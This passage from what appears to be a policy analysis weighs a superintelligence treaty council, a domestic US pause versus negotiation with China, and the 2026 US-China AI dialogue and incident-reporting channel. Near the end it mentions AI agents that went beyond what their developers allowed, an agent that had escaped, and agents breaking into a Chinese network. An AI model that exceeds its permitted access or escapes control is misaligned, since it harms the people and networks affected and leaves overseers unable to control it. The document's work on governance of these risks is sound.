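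At first, only the United States and China would have much say. Suppose a French company wanted to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. It would have to give the technical body access to its code and data, then get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. France would have no vote on the council unless the United States and China agreed to admit it.

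This arrangement would make decisions quicker, and any treaty has to satisfy the two leading AI powers anyway. But other countries would have to trust two rivals that also compete with them commercially. Adding members would make the council fairer, but under the present voting rules each new member would get a veto, which could make urgent changes to the limits impossible.

The safeguards against tyranny work by making it hard for the council to act. They could therefore weaken the protection against superintelligence, because the council would also find it harder to lower an outdated limit. The 30-day emergency power is a reasonable compromise, as long as the council's members are willing to extend a change they dislike.

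### Whether to slow down at home first

Amodei, who considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, wants democratic countries to slow down together before seeking agreements with authoritarian ones. The AI Futures Project instead favors an early pause followed by negotiation. MIRI accepts that preparations must begin at home but does not think a domestic slowdown is enough.

The main constraint on a domestic pause is time. If the United States leads China by six months and China continues at full speed, a complete stop would use up the lead in six months, and development at half speed would use it up in a year. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, with interruptions, negotiating the START treaty on nuclear weapons.

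This simple calculation probably exaggerates how quickly China would catch up, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer to learn from. They also have fewer of the best chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making such chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the United States has more time to slow down safely than the gap between current models suggests.

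An early pause by the United States would let negotiators start before AI automates most research and before governments build secret data centers. It could also show China that the United States was serious. But the United States would lose some of its lead before China had promised anything, leaving American negotiators with less to offer. It could limit that loss by pausing for a stated period and extending the pause only if China took specific steps in return.

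Milder measures, such as a 60–90-day waiting period, carry less risk. AI Futures Project forecasts suggest that such a period would delay advanced AI by only a few months, which is within a six-month US lead, so the United States could adopt one without waiting for China. A halt lasting many years would need agreement from China and, before long, from everyone else.

MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty begins with modest steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. Much of this is compatible with what Amodei proposes, so he and MIRI could support the same first steps while disagreeing about what those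 steps should lead to.

### Washington

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence," or SI, so its statements about SI are not limited to the superhuman systems that MIRI wants to ban. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position appears to rule out an international body with authority over American training runs.

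Trump has been more open to limited measures. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," though he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also said "whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If he believes that, he has good reason to want China to stop but very little reason to let Chinese inspectors decide what American companies may train.

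Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, says the United States must stay ahead. He regards advanced American models as the best defense against dangerous Chinese ones. In November, the administration tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls may preserve the American lead that would make a domestic slowdown safer, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing that chip monitoring is for everyone's safety.

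The administration has relied on voluntary commitments at home. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he described as the companies policing themselves, according to the Associated Press. The accord gives China no assurance, since any of the six could withdraw. Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

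### Beijing

Chinese leaders talk more readily about international cooperation but have not offered to halt development either. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American chip rules, and the Chinese government has responded to American talk of slowing down by complaining about Cold War thinking.

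After Amodei and Altman published essays on November 30, prominent Chinese experts criticized the American companies' proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake set the pace. He favored safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

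Both men advise on or study Chinese policy but do not set it, though their views are useful evidence of what China might accept. Gao's exception could cover many of the 2026 incidents, in which agents went beyond what their developers had allowed. Compulsory incident reporting would be much easier to negotiate than a ban on training, because each country could keep developing AI and would benefit from the other's warnings.

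### The US–China dialogue

The two governments announced a dialogue on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September but could not agree on its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The announcements were otherwise almost identical. Both governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and another exchange in or by November.

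Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round, in September. The governments scheduled the second for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the November talks will probably cover how to classify AI risks, what incidents the governments must report and how quickly, and how to include more countries. It sensibly points out that the governments cannot coordinate a response to serious risks until they agree on which risks are serious.

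Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, although VOA found no such commitment in the written statements. If both countries honored the agreement, it could prevent a dangerous mistake in a crisis, but it would not limit training or affect a civilian AI agent that had escaped.

The United States and China have begun to build a communication channel, which belongs to the second stage of MIRI's path to a treaty. They have not completed the first stage, because neither has a full register of its own chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

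The incident channel is the part of this diplomacy most likely to help with agents that are already running. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, American officials could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack and help shut the agents down. But as of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials also can't send a warning until somebody works out whose agents they are, and OpenAI took a week to do that in July.
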